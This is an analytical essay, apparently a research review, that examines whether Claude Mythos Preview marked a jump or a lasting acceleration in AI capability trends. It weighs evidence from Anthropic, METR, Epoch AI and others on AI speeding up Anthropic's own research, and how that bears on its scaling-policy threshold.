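Here "base" is the ability a model has without extended reasoning, "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid over time. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until the last one and then levels off. On this view, the exponential trend comes from a series of separate technologies whose gains each eventually level off, and it continues only if researchers keep finding new ones. Their fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

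The single sigmoid now looks wrong. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, which this one places in June 2025, so no model's horizon could have exceeded twice the level at that date. At the pace METR measured from 2023 onward, one doubling every 131 days, horizons would have grown fivefold between June 2025 and April 2026. METR kept adding models to its chart until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian still describe the increase as exponential. The two-sigmoid version is harder to test because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, two months after the chart ends, so the chart can't yet show which forecast is better. Ge and colleagues said their aim was to show that a plateau was plausible.

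### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first released it only to selected organisations, largely because it was good at hacking. To judge whether the model broke the trend, Anthropic used the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index (ECI). The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

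Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its own record-setting models, each at its best setting, with one line for models up to a chosen breakpoint and the other for those after it. A slope ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6.

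A simplified calculation shows why the ratio varies so much. Suppose scores rise by b points a month, and a new model comes out T months after the breakpoint with a lead of L months. The model is then b(T + L) points above the level at the breakpoint, where the old trend would have risen only bT. If the second line runs straight from the breakpoint to the new model, then

slope ratio = b(T + L)/(bT) = 1 + L/T

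With a lead of five months, the ratio is 3.5 if the breakpoint is two months before the new model, 2.0 if it is five months before, and 1.4 if it is a year before. A high ratio may therefore mean only that the breakpoint was recent, and we can't use it to tell a single jump from a lasting increase in speed. Anthropic noted that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models and recalculating the ratio. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic reports that the ratio was relatively stable when it removed data, but that the size of the bend varied significantly across its tests. The upward direction of the bend is therefore better established than its size.

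Anthropic's main concern was the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its level precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered its score. Anthropic's error bars cover part of this uncertainty because they come from 100 recalculations, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. They don't cover the ordinary scatter of models around the trend line.

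That scatter is hard to estimate from so few models. Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line through its eight earlier record-setting models, or about five months ahead at 13.6 points a year. Assuming the eight models were evenly spaced, the forecast-error formula would put that gap inside the 95% interval if the typical scatter was at least 1.9 points. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after, was only 1.0 point above the same line.

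### Ahead of Anthropic's trend or of everyone's

Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models. If the company had been behind its rivals, it could have jumped ahead of its own trend just by catching up. A blog post from May 2026, *How good is Mythos?*, makes this argument and estimates how far Mythos Preview is ahead of the leading models from all developers.

| Score | Trend | Estimated lead | Uncertainty range |
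|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's models | 5 to 7 months | not given |
| AECI converted to the ECI scale | All developers | 1.6 months | −1 to 4 |
| ECI from public benchmarks | All developers | 1 month | −1 to 3.7 |
| ECI with a changed set of benchmarks | All developers | 2 months | 0.3 to 4.5 |

The second row is the most informative because it starts from Anthropic's own score and changes mainly the comparison models. Most of the lead disappears in that row. The conversion is approximate because it relies on the few models that have both scores.

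Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, seems to have been slightly behind the trend. It scored 155.2 on the ECI, while Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models had reached about 157 by then, which put the model about six weeks behind. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. This was a very large improvement for Anthropic, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95% in March.

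The bend in Anthropic's trend could be real even if Anthropic was only catching up, because catching up requires a developer to improve faster than its rivals for a while. But the baseline has to match the claim. Anthropic's own models are the right baseline for judging whether Anthropic sped up, while judging whether AI as a whole jumped ahead requires a baseline that includes every developer's models.

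The smaller lead also depends on which date is used. *How good is Mythos?* dates the other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, when only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, two months later. A lead of one or two months would disappear if it were counted from that release. For an evaluator who wants to know when an ability first existed, even the announcement date may be too late, because developers often finish models well before they release them.

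Estimates from single benchmarks varied even more. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend by the post's estimate. Scores on that benchmark had barely risen for nearly a year, and dividing even a modest gain by such a slow rate of progress gives a lead of many months. OpenAI had also reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. If no model could fairly solve the faulty problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of them. It may have seen solutions in training, though Anthropic concluded that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the improvement. The lead was about three months on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with different problems, and 1.2 months on Humanity's Last Exam without web search.

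### Two estimates of the lead in cybersecurity

The disagreement was greater for hacking skills. Epoch AI combined its cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and fitted a straight line to results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. *How good is Mythos?* estimated leads of 0.75 months for Mythos Preview and 1.36 for GPT-5.5. Its 90th percentile for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference well.

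The two analyses probably used different versions of the model. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one, which it gave to its partners in April. Some of the first outside tests used the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* reports that no model had completed Cooling Tower, a difficult simulated attack that AISI uses. According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts. An evaluator who measured the early version correctly would still get the wrong residual for the version the partners used.

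The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *How good is Mythos?*, the strongest evidence against a large jump is CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is nearly saturated, which would hide a large lead.

Much of the lead in Epoch AI's index comes from newer, harder tests such as ExploitGym and the similar ExploitBench. These tests leave more room for a strong model to stand out, but few earlier models have results on them. The index may therefore overestimate their difficulty and exaggerate the lead. Ho and colleagues suspected the same problem in their own index. But Epoch AI had to leave out the Cooling Tower successes because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed, so the index may also miss part of the improvement.

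The comparison would change again if spending on the two models were equal. GPT-5.5 costs a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, according to *How good is Mythos?*, so an attacker with a fixed budget might do just as well with the cheaper model.

### More recorded vulnerabilities, but also more spending

Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can exploit a vulnerability it has been told about. Finding unknown vulnerabilities is a separate skill, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for this in source code, so it looked at public records from 21 organisations. These organisations recorded 142% more high or critical vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase began when Mythos Preview came out, and the May figure may still rise because vulnerabilities take time to reach the public record.

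As a residual, this is enormous: about 3.6 times the baseline in May. But the baseline assumes the amount of searching that was normal in 2025. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, it also offered up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI started a similar programme. The number found depends on both the spending and the number found per dollar:

vulnerabilities found = spending × vulnerabilities found per dollar

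If spending on searches rose 3.6-fold and the number of discoveries per dollar stayed the same, spending alone would explain the recorded increase, with no improvement in the models. If spending tripled, discoveries per dollar rose by only 20%. Nobody has published the spending before and after, so we can't tell from the record how much of the increase came from spending and how much from better models. Returns may also fall as searches use up the easier discoveries, in which case an even larger increase in spending could have produced the same total.

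A better baseline would come from giving an older model the same budget and the same code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came closest to such a test, because they had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But those tools had already found many of curl's problems, so there may have been little left to find, which makes the result weak evidence about less carefully checked software.

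The company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's ability. This suggests that earlier models could have found more vulnerabilities with enough spending, though recognising a vulnerability may be easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. These improvements save human time, but a count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure them.

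### Whether the jump lasted

After a single jump, later models should stay about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview was, but if progress has become lastingly faster, the gap should keep growing. The scores of two later releases, Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, provide a test of these predictions. The table uses the slopes from Anthropic's original fits.

| Period | Actual gain on the AECI | Expected at 15.5 points a year | Expected at 28.8 | Expected at 67.4 |
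|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, 63 days | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, 84 days | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 15.5 |

Both gains are close to the old rate and far below the highest slope. In June, Anthropic called the result for Mythos 5 inconsistent with gains that build on each other from one model to the next. That was a strong conclusion to draw from one new model, because Mythos 5 scored 161.3 with a 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4, and a lasting rise to 28.8 points a year would have added only 2.3 points to its expected score. The second period strengthens the case, because the models gained 4.9 points over both periods, while the steeper slope of 28.8 implies 11.6. The gains also show no sign of the plateau that Ge and colleagues considered plausible, at least up to September.

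Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend even though they came out after Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above that trend. So for a few months, the conclusion depended on which models the evaluator counted. Anthropic's slope ratio includes only models that set a new record, so Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not change it. Part of the jump in April may therefore reflect the arrival of a new class of model, with slower change in the existing one.

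Comparing scores from different months also needs care, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. Mythos 5 fell from 161.29 in June to 159.46 in September, although the model had not changed. This 1.8-point drop is within the error bars, but it is larger than a month's progress and nearly as large as the gain from one Mythos model to the next. Opus 5 first scored 162.1, slightly more than the 161.98 that Mythos 5.1 scored later, so an evaluator comparing the published scores would conclude that progress had stopped. In the September calculation, which includes both models, Opus 5 scores 160.73, 1.25 points below Mythos 5.1.

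By September, Anthropic interpreted the jump as "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". The AECI results favour that explanation over a lasting doubling of the pace, but their intervals are wide enough that a smaller acceleration is also possible. However, METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

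## Deciding whether AI itself explains Anthropic's faster progress

Anthropic uses Claude for much of its own research, so AI may be one reason its models have improved faster since late 2025. If AI is the main reason, each better model could speed up work on the next one. More computers, more staff or a better training method could also have raised the pace, but they wouldn't create the same feedback loop. The capability index can't separate these causes because it measures only how good each model is. Estimating how much of the residual each cause explains requires evidence from inside the company, and Anthropic made the first attempt.

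### Anthropic's four reasons in April 2026

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave four reasons for not crediting AI with the model's jump above the trend.

The first came from interviews with the people behind the advances Anthropic could identify. Anthropic concluded that they had made these advances without much help from AI. Only older, weaker models were available at the time, which supports that conclusion. But researchers probably know which ideas were their own better than they know how long the work would have taken without AI-written code. The interviews also leave open the cause of any gains Anthropic couldn't identify. Anthropic considered the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

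Second, when Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Following up impressive claims protects against exaggeration, but it can't detect help that nobody thought to report. For example, if AI saved every researcher a fifth of the working week, they would get as much done as a staff 25% larger, even though nobody would credit the AI with a discovery.

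The third reason was that AI had not made staff productive enough. Employees surveyed estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that faster work on single tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity increase roughly ten times as large. That requirement looks too high. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guessed that research and development as a whole would go twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. By that estimate, a fourfold increase would have been enough to double the pace, if the employees' estimates were accurate.

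The survey answers were probably too high as well. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a literal reading, in which AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He thought this very unlikely. Anthropic may therefore have been right that AI wasn't doubling its progress, but because the survey exaggerated how much AI helped, not because a fourfold increase in productivity would have been too small to double it.

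Finally, Anthropic found in daily use that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. This is good evidence against full automation but weak evidence against acceleration, because AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR (2026) had already made this objection to Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research.

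The interviews are the strongest of the four reasons, but they apply only to the models Anthropic had built by April. They couldn't show what would happen once researchers had used Mythos Preview for several months.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR examined that later period with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

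The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This avoids part of the dating problem that affected estimates of Mythos Preview's lead, since a model can help with research before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

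METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a twofold pace on well-specified tasks. Most of the team supported this estimate, which drew on several kinds of evidence. The AECI was the main one METR could publish.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
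| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Brinsa explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. The range in the second row comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which changes the spacing between strong models on the index. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The interval excludes a speed-up of only 10%, but the speed-up could still be that small under a reasonable change in the method.

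METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement and mean that the 1.9 partly reflects an error in the baseline. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case Anthropic did speed up and the comparison with other developers is misleading.

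Up to September, the public AECI scores had supported a single jump, but the unreleased models changed that picture. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models. They also led METR to consider a lasting change of pace more plausible than a jump alone. But a jump and a smaller change of pace can occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Assuming that the new model took ten weeks to affect research raises the ratio only to 1.69. With so few models, a line with both a jump and a bend will usually fit well, so this result offers an alternative to METR's account but doesn't refute it.

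METR was confident that it could exclude one cause of the faster progress, training compute, because its growth had not sped up. A company that increases training compute fourfold every year gets a similar contribution to progress each year, which the earlier trend already includes. The finding doesn't cover the compute that researchers use for experiments, which became the subject of a later dispute.

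The estimate of AI's own contribution was much less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, an 80% share for AI means that other causes alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast. If it was progressing only 1.4 times as fast, other causes alone would have made progress 1.08 times as fast.

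EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third, whom dprkay quotes, favoured a non-AI cause that Anthropic had redacted.

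Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish a list of what was missing, which included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

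Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%. One reason to trust that judgement is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

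### Reasoning training that arrived late

Some critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main cause. In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared Anthropic's speedup with the one that Epoch AI found across the industry in 2024. The earlier speedup, nostalgebraist argues, was actually a change at OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models and whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025, and this change appears in both Epoch AI's public index and Anthropic's own.

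Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. A developer's pace can therefore double for other reasons. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit as OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year later. If AI assistance had caused a separate doubling, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have had only one doubling.

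The timing of the 2024 change could also affect METR's estimate for all developers. METR's baseline period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. If the industry's pace doubled in September 2024 and then stayed constant, the baseline would contain about six months at the old pace and thirteen at the new one, averaging 1.7 times the old pace. Progress after October 2025 would look 1.2 times as fast as the baseline even without any new acceleration. If METR used this period for the estimate of 1.4, half of the apparent increase could come from the baseline.

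That calculation can't explain the 1.9 for Anthropic, because nostalgebraist finds no change in Anthropic's pace in 2024. Anthropic released a model that reasons at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the late-training explanation works only if Anthropic didn't expand this kind of training until later that year. METR could have checked this, because it saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each area of training, but the public can't, because the relevant evidence was redacted.

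Both accounts may also be right, but about different months. METR thinks that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies to October 2026. New reasoning training could have started the acceleration, and AI could have sustained it as the first gains ran out. Future models may help distinguish between the accounts. A new training method could keep the pace at a constant higher level, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. AI assistance should instead keep increasing the pace as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. If AI assistance is the cause, other developers with equally good coding agents should speed up too.

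### More compute for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but argues that METR credited AI with too much of the acceleration. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI lets them prepare more experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Part of the acceleration would then come from the extra compute.

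To divide the credit, Tadepalli uses a model that Greenblatt had proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress is the rate at which a developer improves its algorithms and training methods. Labour is the work of people and AI together, and research compute is the compute used for experiments. The exponents determine how much each input matters. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, doubling research compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, and doubling both doubles it.

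Suppose software progress has doubled and research compute is twice what the old pace would have required. Compute alone explains a factor of 1.37, which leaves 2/1.37 = 1.46 for labour. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute, and its last column gives labour's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Research compute | Speed-up from compute | Speed-up left for labour | Increase in labour needed | Labour's share |
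|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.5 times | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.5 times | 74% |
| Doubled | 1.37 | 1.46 | 2 times | 55% |
| Tripled | 1.64 | 1.22 | 1.4 times | 29% |

The first row gives the same 3.5-fold increase that METR guessed in July. The company could still have bought computers in the "unchanged" case. Because improvements get harder to find, labour and research compute both have to grow just to keep progress at its old pace, and only growth beyond that can explain an acceleration. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, but hiring is part of labour, so it helps to explain the acceleration only if it has sped up.

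Tadepalli argues that the increase in compute depends on how much more productive researchers become. More productive researchers have more good experiments waiting to run, so each extra unit of compute is more valuable. If compute costs the same per unit however much Anthropic uses, the best response in this model is to increase it by the same factor as labour. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% assigns 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help and 36% to compute, so AI's share falls below half.

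This result depends on how much compute Anthropic moved to research. Experiments compete for compute with training new models and serving customers, so the company may have to give up more for each additional unit. If AI made researchers four times as productive but research compute only doubled, labour would account for 71% of the joint contribution of labour and compute, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 57%. Anthropic could probably afford a large increase in research compute, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). But revenue had grown that fast for some time, so that growth isn't evidence that research compute began to grow faster in late 2025.

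The missing figure is the growth of research compute before and after October 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures that the company wants developers to share with the public, one of which is how they allocate compute. Those data could supply the figure if they separated experiments from the final training of models and went back far enough before October 2025.

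Even with that figure, AI's share would depend on the counterfactual. If Anthropic had no AI assistance but kept its current research compute, the slowdown would measure AI's direct effect, which Tadepalli's 44% describes. If Anthropic had never had AI assistance, it would also have had less reason to move compute into research, so it would not have the extra compute either. By Tadepalli's reasoning, AI caused that increase, so AI's total effect would still be 80%. The disagreement with METR is therefore partly about which effect to count. This matters for policy because a limit on research compute, which Tadepalli favours, could slow progress even if AI originally caused the acceleration.

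The model also covers only software, while METR's figure measures the overall improvement in capability, which depends on training compute too. Training compute grew no faster than before, so if software had accounted for half the earlier progress, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that software progress sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3. If labour and research compute are equally important, and research compute grew no faster than before, labour would have to increase by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty in the speed-up and in AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase four to nine times, or perhaps ten times once she accounts for new ideas having become harder to find.

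Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. If research compute had doubled relative to the old path, tripling software progress would require only a 4.2-fold increase in labour, using the formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The staff figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight.

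### Why surveys and trials no longer give a clean comparison

In principle, an experiment could replace these estimates. Researchers would do some tasks with AI and some without, in random order, and the difference would show how much AI helped. METR ran such a trial with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

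By February 2026, METR no longer trusted its follow-up trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* attributes this mainly to many more developers refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most. Suppose AI makes half of all developers 1.2 times as fast and the other half 3 times as fast. If everyone in the second group refuses, the trial will find a speed-up of 1.2 times, however many developers it recruits.

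METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Time was also hard to measure. A developer who supervises three AI agents for an hour might count one hour of work or three, which changes the measured speed-up by a factor of three. METR concluded that the new data gave an unreliable signal and that refusals had probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

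A trial at Anthropic would have further problems. If half the researchers stopped using AI, they would run fewer experiments, and the other half might get their unused compute. The difference between the groups would then exaggerate AI's effect on the company as a whole. The group without AI would also be working with programs and habits that developed around AI, so it wouldn't resemble Anthropic before AI assistance. Removing AI from the whole company for several months would solve the first problem but not the second, and no developer is likely to agree to it.

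Surveys avoid the refusals by asking people to imagine the comparison. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI had made people's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR expected the speed estimate to be higher because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have considered not worth doing. For example, an employee who finishes three reports in the time of one hasn't tripled the value of their work if nobody needed the other two. METR doubted the size of the estimates, partly because its own staff gave the lowest answers.

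Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These figures may be useful for judging change over time if people exaggerate by the same factor each year. But respondents estimated the 2025 value in 2026, so they could have adjusted it to fit their belief that the tools had improved.

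METR had earlier criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The sample was small, the questions offered too few answers, and their wording could have influenced respondents. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

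Records of output don't depend on memory, but they are hard to convert into research progress. In its July note, METR concluded that if Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code, this would be consistent with their being more than twice as productive, though some of the code might add nothing to the research because people write more when it is easy and fun. The conversion depends on how much of research is coding. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, the same project would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56% of the original time, making the researcher only 1.8 times as fast.

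### The decision that depends on the cause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do, has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, plausibly caused the increase.

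The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its main products and systems. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction. The best tests based on research tasks had become saturated, so the rating depended more on estimates of the speed-up.

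The private version, which METR could read, was closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just below 2 according to Brinsa. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording made an uncertain result sound clear, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates.

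METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to apply before the risk becomes high.

Whether Anthropic has observed a doubling depends on the earlier rate of progress. dprkay reads the recent slope of METR's chart as about 29 points a year, so a doubling requires an earlier rate of at most 14.5. Anthropic's earlier trend lines of 13.6 and 15.5 points a year give ratios of 2.1 and 1.9. The comparison is approximate because scores shift each time the index is recalculated, but a difference of 2 points a year in the baseline is enough to change the answer.

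METR's estimate also uses a slightly different baseline from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly in those nineteen months, as METR considered possible, the policy's baseline is higher and the ratio is lower. If AI was already helping by 2025, progress may have been slower in the part of that period without much AI help, which would make the ratio higher.

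The condition about cause is easier to meet than METR's 80% might suggest, because AI's role only has to be plausible. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. nostalgebraist's account would count against that conclusion, because it attributes the progress to a new training method, not to AI doing research. Tadepalli's account leaves the question open. The policy excludes faster growth in compute but, as Cotra describes it, doesn't address compute that the company added because AI had made compute more useful.

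In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the observed ratio is 1.9 or 2.1. But the forecast still depends on what is causing the acceleration. If the cause is AI, better models should push the pace further past 2, while the gains from a training method that arrived late could level off. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but the company redacted the details.
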